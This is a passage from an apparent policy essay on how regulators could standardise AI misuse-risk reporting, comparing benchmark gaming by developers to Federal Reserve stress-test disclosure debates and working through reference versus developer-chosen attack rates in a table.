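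Unlike the other reference assumptions, there is a good reason to hold the baseline success rate constant. Updating it for every release would hide the accumulated increase across releases. Suppose 1% of attempts succeeded before useful AI, 2% succeed with current models, and a new model would raise this to 2.4%. With 50 attempts a year, the new model adds 0.2 successes a year compared with current models, but 0.7 compared with a world without them. Developers should probably report both results and date each baseline.

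### Developers who aim at the reference

Developers can tailor their results to any published method. A company that knows the standard harness and token budget could report only its score under those conditions, even if a better harness would produce a much higher one. The gap can be large, as it was between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

The Fed's governors have been arguing about the same problem. Banking associations complained that the stress tests were opaque and unpredictable, and in 2025 the Fed proposed publishing full details of its models and inviting comments on both the models and the scenarios. FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes* reports that Governor Michael Barr, in a September speech, compared full disclosure to handing out the test in advance. When the Fed voted on the proposals in October, Barr warned in *Statement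 on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks could game the tests and that the tests could become an "ossified exercise" that would provide "illusory comfort".

Governor Christopher Waller, by contrast, argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Waller, 2025) that disclosure would make the Fed more accountable, increase confidence that the tests were fair, and bring in feedback that improved the models and scenarios. The Fed also expected that banks could plan better if they knew how a new line of business would affect their requirements, but Barr thought they could use the same knowledge to game the test.

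The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported the vote as 6 to 1. Barr still objected that the test would lose credibility. The reforms are too new for anyone to know whether banks will exploit them.

For AI, the two sides' arguments apply to different inputs. Publishing an attack rate gives a developer little to exploit, because training its model doesn't change how many criminals exist. It also lets police forces, insurers and rival developers point out errors, as Waller would expect. Barr's warning is much stronger for test tasks, because a developer can train its model on them once they are published. An outside body could publish the attack rate, scoring rule and token budget but keep the tasks secret.

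Developers could still lobby for a low attack rate, and a shared figure gives them all the same target. The body that sets the figure therefore needs as much independence from developers as auditors do. It should also publish its calculations, as Murray and colleagues did, so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

### Standards that arrive too early

Barr's word "ossified" also applies to a method that a regulator writes into a standard, because companies then build procedures around it and researchers have less reason to look for something better. If a regulator had made SWE-bench Verified the standard test of programming ability in 2025, developers would have had to keep reporting the score after OpenAI's February 2026 audit exposed the benchmark's faulty tasks, until the regulator changed the rule.

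The Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" without prescribing particular tests, so that developers can adopt a better method as soon as it exists. But a single requirement can't provide both full flexibility and full comparability. Under this one, two companies can comply with different tests, harnesses and budgets, and their results may not be comparable.

Reporting rules and definitions are safer to fix early than particular benchmarks or harnesses. A rule that every score must come with its token budget, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating would remain useful even after testers replaced every task, as would a definition of what counts as one attempt at a crime. A regulator could therefore require a particular benchmark or harness for a limited period and let developers add a better test of their own. When the standard changes, testing a few models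 with both versions would let people compare old and new results.

### Reporting reference values and own values

None of this requires developers to give up their own estimates. They could calculate the result of their safety case with the reference values and again with their own. Suppose a reference body put attempts at 50 a year, with a plausible range from 20 to 150. With the same 1% baseline and the uplift ratios from before, the two developers would report:

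| Extra successes a year | Developer's own attack rate | 20 attempts | 50 attempts | 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.5 (100 attempts) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Developer B | 0.4 (20 attempts) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

A regulator with a limit of 0.5 can see that B's safety case depends on an attack rate at the bottom of the range. A's also depends on the attack rate, but it holds for up to 100 attempts. The regulator could ask B for evidence that its vetting keeps attackers away, instead of arguing about the whole safety case.

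The true attack rate is the same for both models, so the comparison has to stay within one of the three columns, each of which uses a shared rate. In every column, B's figure is four times A's. A's range of 0.1 to 0.75 overlaps with B's range of 0.4 to 3.0 only because the ranges span different attack rates, so the overlap doesn't mean that nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. Unlike uncertainty about the attack rate, uncertainty about uplift doesn't cancel out, and each developer would have to report it separately.

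Reporting both results also takes little extra work, since the developer has already built the calculation. It is harder to choose which result should decide whether a release may go ahead. If the regulator always uses the higher one, B can't get a more favourable decision by assuming fewer attackers than the reference does. But A, whose own attack rate is twice the reference, would be penalised for its caution and could halve its reported risk by switching to the reference value of 50. After a few rounds, developers would have little reason to publish estimates above the reference, and the regulator would lose the disagreement that could reveal an error in the reference.

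It might be better for the regulator to rank models by the reference result and, before applying a limit, require evidence for any departure from that result in either direction. A developer that believed the reference attack rate was too low could send its evidence to the body that set the rate. If the evidence was good, the body would raise the rate for everyone, and the cautious developer would no longer be the only one disadvantaged by the higher figure.
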